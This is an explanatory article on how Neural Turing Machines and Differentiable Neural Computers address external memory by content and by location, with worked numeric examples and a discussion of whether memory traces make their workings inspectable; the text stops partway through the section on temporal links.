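# Content-based and location-based addressing of external memory in neural networks, and whether it makes memory access inspectable

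## How does a neural network read and write an external memory?

An external memory is a table of numbers that a neural network can read from, and usually write to, while it processes its input. Each row holds one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The table is separate from the two places where neural networks ordinarily store information, which are the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the hidden state (a vector that a recurrent network carries from one step of its input to the next). The two best-known designs came from Google DeepMind. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) introduced the Neural Turing Machine (NTM), and *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC).

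These networks learn to choose memory rows by their content, their location, or the order in which they were written. Each choice is a set of numbers that a researcher can record, so people have hoped that an external memory would let them inspect a network's workings in a way that a hidden state does not. How well this works depends a good deal on the arithmetic of reading and writing, which is simple enough to do by hand.

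### Why keep the memory separate

A conventional computer separates its processor from its memory. The processor does arithmetic on operands that it fetches from their addresses in random-access memory (RAM). When they introduced the DNC, Graves and colleagues named two advantages of this separation. A program can store new information without changing the processor, and it can treat the contents of memory as variables. For example, the same multiplication routine works on any two numbers because only the addresses it reads from have to change.

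Ordinary neural networks use the same weights and hidden state for both storage and computation, so a network generally has to be bigger to remember more. Doubling the hidden state of an LSTM, the recurrent network usually used for comparison in this work, roughly quadruples the number of weights, while adding rows to an NTM's memory adds no weights. A DNC can even train with one size of memory and run with a larger one. Its designers use "external" to mean that the network behaves the same whatever the size of the memory, as long as the memory does not fill up.

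The controller is the network that receives the input, issues the reads and writes, and produces the output. In the comparison with a computer, the controller is the processor and the memory matrix is the RAM. If the controller is recurrent, its hidden state corresponds to the processor's registers, which hold a few values between operations. Each row of the matrix is a slot, which papers also call a location, cell or word. A head is the part of the controller's output that specifies one read or one write. It is named after the head that moves along the tape of a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. A DNC has one write head and one or more read heads.

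At each step, a DNC's controller receives the next input and the vectors that the read heads returned at the previous step. It uses these and its hidden state to compute instructions for every head. The write head changes the memory before the read heads read it. The network then combines what the read heads return with the controller's own output to produce the output for that step.

A separate memory helps most visibly on inputs longer than those used in training. Graves and colleagues trained networks to copy sequences of up to 20 random binary vectors and then tested them on longer ones. The NTM copied a sequence of 120 with a few local errors and one duplicated vector that pushed the rest back a place, while the LSTM degraded rapidly beyond 20. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, compared NTMs, LSTMs and transformers on six small algorithmic tasks,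 such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, with training inputs of up to 40 symbols and test inputs of 41 to 120. In the best of ten runs on each task, the NTM got every answer exactly right, while the LSTM got at most 14% right and the transformer at most 65%. But only 35% of all the NTM runs reached perfect accuracy. With a separate memory, training seems able to find a general solution, but not reliably.

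### Reading and writing in fractions

A digital computer reads one address at a time. A head in an NTM or a DNC acts on all the slots at once, to different degrees. The numbers that set those degrees are its weighting: one non-negative number w(i) for each slot i, with a total of at most one. The controller can arrive at a weighting by matching contents, by shifting position or by following the order of writing, and the arithmetic that comes afterwards is the same in every case. If M(i) is the vector in slot i, the head returns the read vector

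r = Σ w(i) M(i),

where the sum runs over all the slots. With a weight of 1 on one slot and 0 on the rest, r is exactly that slot's contents. A weighting is sharp when it comes close to this, with nearly all its weight on one slot, and blurred when the weight spreads over many. In the NTM the weights always add up to exactly one. In the DNC they may add up to less, and the missing portion amounts to doing nothing, so a write head with a total weight of zero leaves the memory as it was.

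Writing takes two operations. Along with its weighting, a write head emits an erase vector e, whose elements lie between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Every slot loses part of what it held and then gains part of the new vector:

M(i) ← M(i)[1 − w(i)e] + w(i)a

The multiplication in the first term is element-wise. Erasure sets an element to zero only if the weight and the erase value are both 1, and has no effect if either is 0. Because each element has its own erase value, the controller can overwrite part of a slot's vector and keep the rest. *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026) still uses this equation unchanged in the versions of its model that have a memory.

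Suppose a memory has two slots, each holding two numbers. Slot 1 holds (1, 0), slot 2 holds (1, 1), and the controller should replace the contents of slot 1 with (0, 1). It emits an erase vector of (1, 1), an add vector of (0, 1), and a weighting that falls mostly, but not entirely, on slot 1.

| | Write weight | Before | After erasing | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |
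| Slot 2 | 0.1 | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 1.0) |

A computer would have left (0, 1) in slot 1 and would not have touched slot 2. Here a tenth of the old value survives in slot 1, and the write has leaked into slot 2, whose first element has dropped from 1 to 0.9. Reading with the same weights gives

r = 0.9 × (0.1, 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.9, 1.0) = (0.18, 0.91).

The exact answer would have been (0, 1). Half of the stray 0.18 comes from the incomplete erasure of slot 1 and the other half from slot 2, because the read mixed both slots. The read vector alone doesn't distinguish the two halves.

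The leak matters more when the weighting is less sharp and when the leak recurs more often. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the same write and read return about (0.02, 0.99), which is close enough to (0, 1) for most purposes. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, ten such writes reduce the first element of slot 2 to about 0.35, even though every write targeted slot 1.

### Why every slot gets touched

Blur is a defect for storage, but it allows the network to be trained by gradient descent. This standard training method calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights would change the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The error therefore has to vary smoothly with the weights. If the controller picked a single slot outright, a small change to the weights would nearly always leave the choice the same, but would occasionally switch it to a different slot and make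 the error jump. In neither case would there be a slope for gradient descent to follow.

With a weighting, the read vector r changes smoothly with each weight w(i), at a rate equal to M(i), the contents of slot i. So if slot 2 holds what the answer needed, the gradient points towards more weight on slot 2, even when the head mostly read slot 1. The gradient also passes back through the write. In the example above, a small change to the add vector changes the read vector by 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 times as much. Training can therefore use an error at the moment of reading to correct what the controller wrote many steps earlier, provided that later writes have not erased it. The drawback is that the DNC reads and writes every cell at every time step, as *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) explains.

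In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) gave a network tapes whose heads stand at one position at a time, instead of spreading each read or write over many positions. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, could still train what the network wrote, but not where the heads moved. They trained the movements with Reinforce, a reinforcement-learning method that samples whole sequences of moves and makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforce's gradient estimates are noisy, and they reported that the model was very difficult to train and solved only relatively simple problems, such as reversing a sequence. The advantage of discrete access is that a lookup at a single position often takes the same amount of computation however large the memory is, whereas the computation for a soft read grows in proportion to the number of slots.

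The same trade-off appears in question answering. An early model called the Memory Network picked the highest-scoring stored sentence, and training it required labels that marked which sentences supported each answer. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) replaced this selection with a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The new model could then learn from questions and answers alone, but it was less accurate. On 20 types of simple question, with 1,000 training examples of each, its average error was 12.6%, against 6.7% for the model that had the labels. With 10,000 examples of each, the gap was smaller, with errors of 4.2% and 3.2%.

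A softmax can also come very close to a hard choice. In *Modular Neural Computer* (2026), each slot holds a single number and the weighting is so sharp that a read behaves almost exactly like an ordinary lookup. This sharpness removes most of the leakage in the two-slot example. It also flattens the slope, because small changes in the controller's output barely move the weighting. A network that has to learn where to look therefore cannot simply start with a sharp weighting.

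### Where the idea came from

Retrieval by resemblance goes back at least to 1982, when the physicist John Hopfield described a network that takes an incomplete or distorted pattern and settles into the most similar pattern it has stored. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a popular account of Hopfield's Nobel Prize, compares this to a ball rolling into the nearest valley. Hopfield's network stores its patterns in the connections between its nodes, so its memory is not external. Networks with separate memories appeared around 1990, mostly using stacks, which return the most recent item first. In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993) connected a recurrent network to a stack that could push and pop fractions of an item, for the same reason that NTM heads are blurry, and trained it to recognise balanced parentheses and palindromes.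 They then rounded the trained system into discrete states and actions and extracted an explicit automaton that classified strings of any length correctly. This is an early example of extracting a program from a network with a memory, though the languages were so simple that the researchers knew the right automaton in advance. Interest revived in 2014 with the NTM and the Memory Networks of Weston and colleagues. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) describes the simplest Memory Networks as putting each new item in an empty slot and leaving the rest of the memory unchanged, so all the difficulty was in reading. The NTM could also revise what it had stored. The DNC kept the NTM's general design but changed how heads find slots, adding a way to free slots for reuse and a record of the order in which they were written.

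Attention in a transformer, the type of network behind current large language models, resembles reading from a memory of past tokens (words or pieces of words). The model stores a key vector and a value vector for each token, and every later token receives a weighted sum of the stored values, with more weight on values whose keys match it better. The resemblance is weaker for writing because in the standard design, as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, the model only appends a new key-value pair for each token.

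### What "inspectable" could mean

A trace records a model's read and write weightings at each step. If the weightings are sharp, a plot of the trace with memory slots on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal shows one dark mark per step. Wayne and Graves (2016) report in *Differentiable neural computers*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the DNC, that they could analyse how the network used its memory by visualising which locations it read for which answers. The NTM's designers had already suggested that such patterns are usually easier to interpret than a recurrent network's hidden state.

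Calling a memory "inspectable" on this basis combines four claims that each need their own evidence: that an observer can see which slots the model used, tell what those slots held, show that their contents affected the output, and establish that nothing else affected it.

An observer can easily see which slots the model used, because the trace records them, but the model may use some slots more than others. In the two-slot example, the read weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and an observer who dismissed the 0.1 as noise would miss the source of half the error in the first element.

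The weightings don't show what a slot held. Each slot contains a vector in a code that the network learned during training, so researchers often train a decoder, a simple classifier that tries to recover a known fact from the vector. When a DNC had stored part of the London Underground map, Graves and colleagues used logistic regression to recover the connection in each slot (the origin station, the destination station and the line). The network had stored each connection in its own slot. Slots with a more complicated history are harder to decode. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which simplifies the DNC to make it easier to explain, some of the features that help the full DNC perform well also make its memory operations harder to interpret. They lead it to overwrite slots, or they feed earlier reads back into the controller, which makes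 the meaning of a stored state less clear.

A model can also read a slot and make no use of the result, which can only be detected by intervening. In some experiments, *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* sets the read vector to zero and skips the memory update, so that any loss of accuracy reflects the memory's contribution. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) instead keeps only the memory's contribution to the output and compares the answers with those of the whole network. In training runs that had failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on finding the correct answer. Such a run still produces a trace, because the heads emit weightings whether or not the output depends on them.

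Then there is the bypass, any route by which information reaches the output without passing through the external memory. The NTM and the DNC both have one by design. The DNC's output is

y = υ + Wr,

where υ comes straight from the controller and Wr is the read vectors multiplied by a matrix of learned weights. Faria and Candido Junior give the NTM's output the same form. The 2018 analysis offers a plausible account of how this produces the failed runs: the direct connection trains the controller quickly to answer by itself, while the memory's output is still noisy and so easy to learn to ignore. A recurrent controller opens another route, because its hidden state can hold earlier inputs and earlier reads. For a comparison in *The Kanerva Machine* (2018), the researchers closed both. They removed the controller's direct output, so that the DNC could answer only from what it read, and they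 replaced the usual LSTM with a controller that has no hidden state to carry over between steps. In a standard DNC both routes stay open. An explanation drawn from its trace may then look plausible without being faithful, that is, without reporting what actually caused the output.

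## How does content-based addressing find a slot?

Content-based addressing picks slots by what they hold. The controller emits a vector, and the network compares it with every slot and gives more weight to better matches. DNCs seem to depend heavily on this. Franke, Niehues and Waibel found in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* that trained DNCs read only by content when answering a question. Interpreting a trace therefore largely means working out why one slot matched better than another.

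### From key to weighting

A lookup starts with a key k, a vector of the same length as a slot, which the controller emits for each head. The network scores every slot by its cosine similarity to the key:

D(k, M(i)) = k · M(i) / (|k| |M(i)|)

The dot product k · M(i) multiplies the two vectors element by element and adds up the results, and |k| is the length of k. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the angle between the vectors, so the score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The network then multiplies each score by the key strength β, a positive number that the controller also emits, and a softmax turns the results into a weighting:

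w(i) = exp(β D(k, M(i))) / Σ exp(β D(k, M(j))),

where the sum runs over all slots j. Graves and colleagues introduced this lookup in the NTM and kept it in the DNC, where they required β to be at least 1.

Suppose the key is (1, 0) and the memory has three slots.

| Slot contents | Cosine similarity | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
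| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.18 | almost 0 |

With β = 1, the head reads about (0.69, 0.44), which isn't close to the contents of any slot. With β = 10, it reads about (0.99, 0.01). The weights depend only on the differences between scores. The first slot scores 0.4 higher than the second, so it gets exp(0.4β) times as much weight, which is about 1.5 times at β = 1 and 55 times at β = 10.

A very large β would always return the single best match. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes this as ideal without noise but fragile with it, because a small disturbance can switch the read to a different slot.

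The same β also gives a blurrier weighting in a larger memory. If one slot matches perfectly and all the others score 0, the matching slot gets a weight of e^β / (e^β + n − 1), where n is the number of slots. At β = 5 this is 0.91 with 16 slots but only 0.37 with 256. (Empty slots count too, because in practice they score 0.) Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n if β is fixed and the scores are bounded, as cosine similarities always are. According to Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, singling out one item requires its lead in score over the others, multiplied by β, to exceed about log n. A controller could emit a larger β for a larger memory, but training on small memories does little to teach it this.

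In Mohsenvand's experiments with attention layers, which use the same softmax, one network learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16 but was right only 42% of the time on sets of 4,096. When Mohsenvand kept the trained weights but replaced the soft reading with a hard one, the network was right on at least 99.96% of sets. It had learned the correct comparisons, but the softmax had blurred them. So a blurred weighting in a trace is weak evidence that the network found no clear match, especially if the memory is large.

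### Retrieving a whole record from part of it

Graves and colleagues explain that the NTM's controller only has to produce a key that approximates part of the stored data, and the lookup returns the exact stored value. They also decoded the last key that a DNC used to follow a route through a stored part of the London Underground map. The key contained no destination, but the slot it matched held the complete connection, including the missing station, Tottenham Court Road.

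Suppose each slot has three parts of equal length (origin, line and destination) and the codes for different stations or lines are at right angles. The key contains the codes for an origin and a line, with zeros for the destination. The correct slot scores 2/(√2 × √3) ≈ 0.82, a slot that shares only the origin scores 0.41, and a slot that shares neither scores 0. At β = 10, the correct slot gets about 59 times as much weight as the slot that shares only the origin. The head returns the whole slot, including the destination, which the controller can use as the origin in its next key.

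Many questions need a chain of lookups like this. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) gives an example from bAbI, the set of 20 types of simple question that Sukhbaatar and colleagues had used to test their model. In the story, Brian is a lion, Bernhard is a lion and Bernhard is white, and the question is what colour Brian is. The network has to look up Brian to find "lion", look up "lion" to find Bernhard, and look up Bernhard to find "white". Each search needs the result of the previous one, so Csordás and Schmidhuber gave their networks three blank steps before every answer.

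Write heads use the same lookup to find a slot to edit. If a slot records that John is in the kitchen and John moves to the hallway, a key for John can find the old record so that the head can overwrite it. In the DNC, the write weighting is

w = g_w [g_a a + (1 − g_a) c],

where c is the result of the content lookup and a is a weighting over unused slots. The controller emits both gates, which lie between 0 and 1. The allocation gate g_a sets the balance between using a fresh slot and editing an existing one, and the write gate g_w scales the whole write, down to nothing if it is 0. If the lookup is blurred, the write leaks into other slots: with the weights from the β = 1 example, a write aimed at the first slot could erase a third of the second.

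In principle, an observer should be able to tell from the gates whether the network was adding a record or revising one. Franke and colleagues plotted the gates for DNCs answering bAbI questions and found that the pattern of use did not seem very meaningful.

### The part being sought lowers the score

In the Underground example, the correct slot scored 0.82 instead of 1, even though it matched everything specified in the key. The key has zeros in place of the destination, so the destination adds nothing to the dot product, but it still adds to the length of the slot, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Csordás and Schmidhuber considered this the most important problem they found in the DNC. If all the elements of a slot have the same size, a key that correctly specifies p of its n elements scores √(p/n), so the score falls as the key specifies less of the slot and leaves more to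 be retrieved.

The worst case is a search for a tag that fills only one element of a slot. A network that has to repeat a sequence several times needs to mark where the sequence begins, and it may use such a tag because the rest of the slot holds data. Suppose the tag is 1 and the other nine elements are data of magnitude 1. If the controller later searches with a key that has 1 in the tag's place and 0 everywhere else, the tagged slot scores only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, while untagged slots score 0. In a memory of 64 slots with β = 10, the tagged slot gets 0.27 of the weight, whereas a score of 1 would have given it more than 0.99.

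Raising β doesn't fully solve this, because the right value depends on the data in the slot, which the controller doesn't yet have. The data can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the key specifies (1, 0) in the first two elements. One slot holds exactly (1, 0) followed by eight data elements of size 1, and scores 0.33. Another holds (0.6, 0.8) followed by zeros, and scores 0.6. The worse match scores higher because its data elements are all zero. In a trace, this would look like a confident choice of the wrong slot, and the cause would be the data elements, which the controller wasn't searching.

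Csordás and Schmidhuber's remedy is to have the controller emit a mask m along with the key. The mask has one number between 0 and 1 for each element, and the network multiplies both the key and the slot by it before comparing them:

w(i) = exp(β D(m ⊙ k, m ⊙ M(i))) / Σ exp(β D(m ⊙ k, m ⊙ M(j))),

where ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. A mask of 1 on the tag and 0 on the data raises the tagged slot's score from 0.32 to 1. In their experiments the researchers kept every mask value above 0.1, because a value close to 0 blocks the gradient through that element, and training slowed down when they allowed it. Even with data elements masked at 0.1, the tagged slot scores 0.96, which still gives it over 0.99 of the weight in the 64-slot example.

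Content-addressable memory chips compare a query with all their stored entries in parallel. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes versions with a feature similar to the DNC's mask, in which cells have a third, "don't-care" state besides 0 and 1. The DNC's mask is graded and learned, though, and the controller can change it at every lookup.

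To check that the network changes the mask, Csordás and Schmidhuber had it store up to 16 random words, each made of two halves. They presented the first halves in random order and asked for the second halves, then did the reverse. The mask changed when the direction switched, and the elements active in one phase were nearly the complement of those active in the other. This helps with inspection because the mask shows which part of the slots the network is searching, which the weighting alone does not. Masking also made many training runs converge much faster on associative recall, a task in which the network sees a series of blocks and then must produce the one that followed a given block.

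The mask changes which elements count, but the comparison is still a cosine. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Hopfield Network* that no fixed measure can guarantee the right match, because similarity depends on the task: "click" resembles "tap" in meaning, "clique" in sound and "clock" in spelling. They train the similarity measure to estimate how likely each stored pattern is to have produced the query. They prove that their method retrieves optimally for noisy, masked and biased queries. Masked queries correspond to the partial keys discussed here.

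### Freed slots still match

A DNC has to reuse slots when its input is longer than its memory. It keeps a usage number for each slot, and after a read the controller can open a free gate f to make the slot available again. With one read head, the fraction of each slot that the network retains is

ψ(i) = 1 − f w(i),

where w(i) is the read weight from the previous step. But in the original design, ψ reduces only the usage number. The old vector stays in the slot until a later write overwrites it, and content lookup takes no account of usage.

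A network might store a sequence, tag its first slot, then repeat the sequence and free each slot as it reads it. If it then stores a second sequence with the same tag, a search for the tag finds both the old slot and the new one. If their scores are equal, the head reads an equal mixture of the two. Someone inspecting the memory could easily miss this by assuming that a slot with zero usage is empty.

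Csordás and Schmidhuber proposed wiping freed slots, by multiplying their old contents by ψ(i) as part of each write:

M(i) ← ψ(i) M(i)[1 − w(i)e] + w(i)a

Here w(i) is the write weight. Scaling down a slot's contents affects the lookup only because programmers add a small constant ε to the denominator of the cosine similarity to avoid dividing by zero. Without ε, the similarity would ignore length, and (0.001, 0) would match as well as (1, 0), which points in the same direction. With ε, a slot's score falls to nearly 0 once its contents are tiny compared with ε. The researchers observed that free gates tend to be almost fully open, which makes ψ small enough for this to happen. A slot whose contents were only halved would match as well as before.

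They tested the change on a task that required copying up to 14 sequences of up to 8 vectors with only 16 memory slots. The original DNC failed and gave blurry output. A version with wiping and sharper links between successively written slots solved the task perfectly. The original DNC had managed shorter versions of the task, and the researchers suspected that it did so by learning a different key for each repetition, which wouldn't work in general. They couldn't confirm this because neither the keys nor the written vectors were easy to interpret. This is discouraging for inspection, because they had designed the task partly to keep the network's workings understandable and could see every number in the trace.

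### How much the fixes helped on bAbI

Csordás and Schmidhuber also trained five versions of the DNC on all 20 bAbI question types together. The 2019 figures are the mean error and its standard deviation across training runs. Link sharpening, the third change in the table, counteracts blurring in the DNC's record of the order in which it wrote to memory.

| Masking | Wiping | Link sharpening | Mean error |
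|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 16.9% ± 5.2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 15.3% ± 3.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 11.0% ± 3.8 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 9.5% ± 1.6 |

The best-scoring version made 43% fewer errors than the plain DNC. Most of the gain seems to come from masking. Adding it to a network that already had the other two changes reduced the error from 15.3% to 11.0%, while adding wiping to a network with masking and sharpening gave no improvement. The three masked versions differ by less than the spread between runs, so we can't tell from the table which of them is best. Wiping matters more when the network reuses its memory many times, as in the copying task.

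None of the versions improved on question type 16, which includes the story about Brian the lion, and their error stayed between 53% and 55%. Franke and colleagues suggest this is because the correct colour appears more than once in many of the training stories, so a network can get over half of the answers right by counting colour words and guessing. Training then does little to make the network learn the chain of lookups. After they pretrained their model on stories in which every colour and animal was different, it solved this type too.

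The 2019 figures were not records, since Franke and colleagues had already reached mean errors of 6.3% and 3.2% in 2018 with DNCs that read only by content and had several other changes to their training and architecture. Azarafrooz (2022), in *Differentiable Neural Computers with Memory Demon*, started from the version with masking and wiping, added a module that adjusts the inputs to keep the memory's contents informative, and got 6.58%. *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering* (2023) reports 2.5%. The 2019 comparison is useful because it isolates the lookup better than these later results do.

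### Storing keys and values apart

A simpler way to keep the sought part out of the score is to store it separately. Like attention in a transformer, a key-value memory matches a query q against a key k(i) in each slot and returns a weighted sum of separate values v(i):

r = Σ w(i) v(i), with w = softmax(q · k(i))

In an ordinary content-addressable memory, the same vector has to serve as both key and value. Using separate vectors lets the keys become easy to tell apart while the values stay faithful to what the network has to remember. Gershman and colleagues compare the keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find a subject but doesn't explain it.

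*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on about 100,000 questions about films. For a fact from a database, the key might be "Blade Runner, directed by" and the value "Ridley Scott". Using the database, the key-value network answered 93.9% of questions correctly, against 78.5% for a similar network that put key and value into one vector. Using Wikipedia articles, the figures were 76.2% and 69.9%. For the articles, the key was a window of seven words, which helps to match the question, and the value was the middle word or the article's title, which is more likely to be the answer.

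The drawback is that the designer decides in advance which part is searchable. Miller and colleagues had to store every fact twice, once in each direction, to answer both "Who directed Blade Runner?" and "What did Ridley Scott direct?" The test with two-part words showed that a masked DNC can search one stored record by either part. However, its controller has to learn which mask to use. Designers can also give a DNC key-value slots. *Augmenting Differentiable Neural Computer with Read Network and Key-Value Memory* combines them with a neural network for reading and reports a 6.6% lower error rate on bAbI and 13% less computing time.

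A model with better lookup may still rely mostly on recent entries. *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (2017) describes a language model with separate keys and values that outperformed earlier models with memories but mainly used the five most recent entries.

A trace of content weights reveals less about a slot's contents when keys are stored separately from values. In a plain DNC, a high content weight implies that the slot's contents resemble the lookup key. In a key-value memory, the weight depends on the stored key and implies nothing about the value. For example, the weight on the slot for "Blade Runner, directed by" would be the same even if the value stored there were the wrong director.

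## How does location-based addressing move between slots?

Content lookup is awkward for playing back a list of arbitrary vectors because it needs a key that resembles the slot's contents, so the controller would have to know something about the next vector before reading it. Location-based addressing instead picks a slot by its place relative to the slots that a head used before, whatever they contain. The NTM moves to neighbouring slots, and the DNC follows the order in which it wrote to them.

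### The NTM's gate, shift and sharpening

Each NTM head starts a step with two weightings: c, the result of a content lookup, and w₀, the weighting that the head ended with at the previous step. Graves and colleagues blend them with a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that the controller emits:

w₁ = g c + (1 − g) w₀

The head uses only the new lookup if g is 1 and only its previous position if g is 0.

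The controller also emits a shift weighting s, which divides a total weight of 1 among the allowed moves. These might be one slot back (−1), no move (0) and one slot forward (+1). The head makes all the moves at once, each in proportion to its weight:

w₂(i) = Σ w₁(j) s(i − j),

where the sum runs over all slots j. If s puts all its weight on +1, the whole weighting moves one slot forward. The slots form a ring, so a head that moves forward from the last slot arrives at the first. Graves and colleagues also tried a version in which the controller emits a single number for the shift. A value of 6.7, for example, means a shift of 6 with weight 0.3 and a shift of 7 with weight 0.7.

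The last operation sharpens the result with an exponent γ of at least 1, which the controller also emits:

w₃(i) = w₂(i)^γ / Σ w₂(j)^γ

Raising the weights to a power above 1 shrinks small weights proportionally more than large ones, and dividing by their sum brings the total back to 1. The head reads or writes with w₃, which becomes w₀ at the next step.

The NTM can therefore find a slot in three ways. With g at 1 and no shift, it uses content alone. With g at 1 and a shift, it can find the start of a block of data by content and then move to an adjacent element. With g at 0, it can step through the memory using shifts alone.

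The final weighting doesn't show how the head reached a slot. A head on slot 6 may have matched the contents of slot 6, matched slot 5 and moved forward one slot, or already been on slot 5 and moved forward. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to record the gate g and the shift weighting s as well as the final weighting. The gate can also take values between 0 and 1. If the head was on slot 2, the lookup finds slot 5 and g is 0.5, a shift of +1 puts half the weight on slot 3 and half on slot 6, and sharpening leaves the two weights equal.

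Later designs keep only some of these steps. In *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, a read is a content lookup followed by a shift of −1, 0 or +1. With no gate, every shift starts from a fresh lookup, so the read head cannot move through memory by position alone. Faria and Candido Junior built an NTM that has shifts but no content lookup. It matched the ordinary NTM's accuracy on long inputs and ran up to ten times faster. Its controller sets each move based on the current input, so the contents of memory don't directly affect where the heads go.

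### How shifts blur a weighting

A softmax never puts exactly all its weight on one move, so every shift spreads the weighting a little. Suppose a head is entirely on slot 5 and should stay there, but the controller emits 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for moving back one slot, staying and moving forward one slot. The head then has 0.8 of its weight on slot 5 and 0.1 on each of slots 4 and 6.

| | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Slot 7 |
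|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one shift | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After two shifts | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| One shift, then sharpening with γ = 2 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0 |

After ten such shifts without sharpening, only 0.29 of the weight would remain on slot 5. With sharpening at every step (γ = 2), the weight on slot 5 settles at about 0.96.

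The spreading also means that a head can't exactly undo a shift, unlike a Turing machine's head. Yang and Rush (2016), in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines*, note that the NTM's soft shifts generally have no inverse. For instance, a head might start on a single slot, move forward with weight 0.9 and stay put with weight 0.1, then move back with the same weights. This leaves 0.82 of its weight on the starting slot and 0.09 on each neighbour.

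Sharpening increases the weight on the slot that already has the most, even if it is the wrong one. If a head should have moved but the controller gave 0.6 to staying and 0.4 to moving, γ = 10 puts 0.98 of the weight on the wrong slot. A sharp weighting in a trace is therefore evidence that the controller's output strongly favoured one slot only if γ was close to 1. With large exponents, a computer can also round all the powers down to zero and then divide by zero. Faria and Candido Junior avoid this by calculating with logarithms.

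### How the DNC finds a free slot

Graves and colleagues gave three reasons for abandoning shifts in the DNC. First, an NTM stores a sequence in a block of adjacent slots, but nothing prevents blocks from overlapping. Second, an NTM cannot mark slots as free for reuse. Third, it loses the order of its writes whenever the write head jumps. If the head writes to slot 5 and then uses content-based addressing to write to slot 20, a read head that later shifts forward from slot 5 reaches slot 6 instead of slot 20.

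The DNC deals with the first two problems by allocating one free slot at a time, wherever it happens to be. Each slot has a usage u between 0 (free) and 1 (fully in use), which starts at 0. At every step the network updates it to

u(i) ← [u(i) + w(i) − u(i) w(i)] ψ(i),

where w is the write weighting from the previous step and ψ is the fraction of each slot that the network retains after opening its free gates. A write with weight 0.9 raises the usage of an empty slot to 0.9, and another with weight 0.5 raises it to 0.95. Only the free gates can bring it down again.

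To choose a slot for new data, the network sorts the slots from least used to most used. Each slot then gets an allocation weight equal to its unused fraction, multiplied by the usages of all the slots ahead of it in the list:

a(i) = [1 − u(i)] × (product of u(j) over all slots j ahead of i)

With usages of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in slots 1, 2 and 3, the order is slot 2, slot 3, slot 1.

| Slot | Usage | Calculation | Allocation weight |
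|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | (1 − 0.9) × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.01 |

The weights add up to 0.91. The missing 0.09 is the product of all three usages, so the total falls as the memory fills up. When every usage is 1, all the allocation weights are 0 and the controller has to free a slot before it can allocate again. Sorting makes the weights jump when a small change in usage swaps two slots in the list. Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when calculating gradients and found that they didn't seem to matter for learning.

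In a fresh memory every usage is 0, so the first slot in the sorted list gets the entire weight, and which slot comes first depends only on how the sort breaks ties. A slot's number therefore has no meaning in a DNC, and a plot of the raw trace can look scattered even when the network behaves in an orderly way. In their plot of the London Underground task, Graves and colleagues rearranged the slots in the order the network wrote to them.

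A slot's number doesn't identify its contents for long, either. The same researchers gave a DNC with 10 slots a series of 10 sequences to copy, 50 vectors in all. The network freed each slot as soon as it had read it, and reused the slots repeatedly. Anyone interpreting a record of the network's reads therefore has to know when each slot was last overwritten as well as which slot was read.

### Following the order of writing

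The DNC's answer to the third problem is the temporal link matrix L, which has a row and a column for every slot. The entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if slot i was the next one written after slot j, and close to 0 otherwise. To keep it up to date, the network needs to know where it last wrote, and it stores this in a precedence weighting p:

p ← [1 − Σ w(i)] p + w

Here w is the current write weighting. A full write replaces p with w, and a step without a write leaves p alone. Before changing p, the network updates each link:

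L(i, j) ← [1 − w(i) − w(j)] L(i, j) + w(i) p(j)

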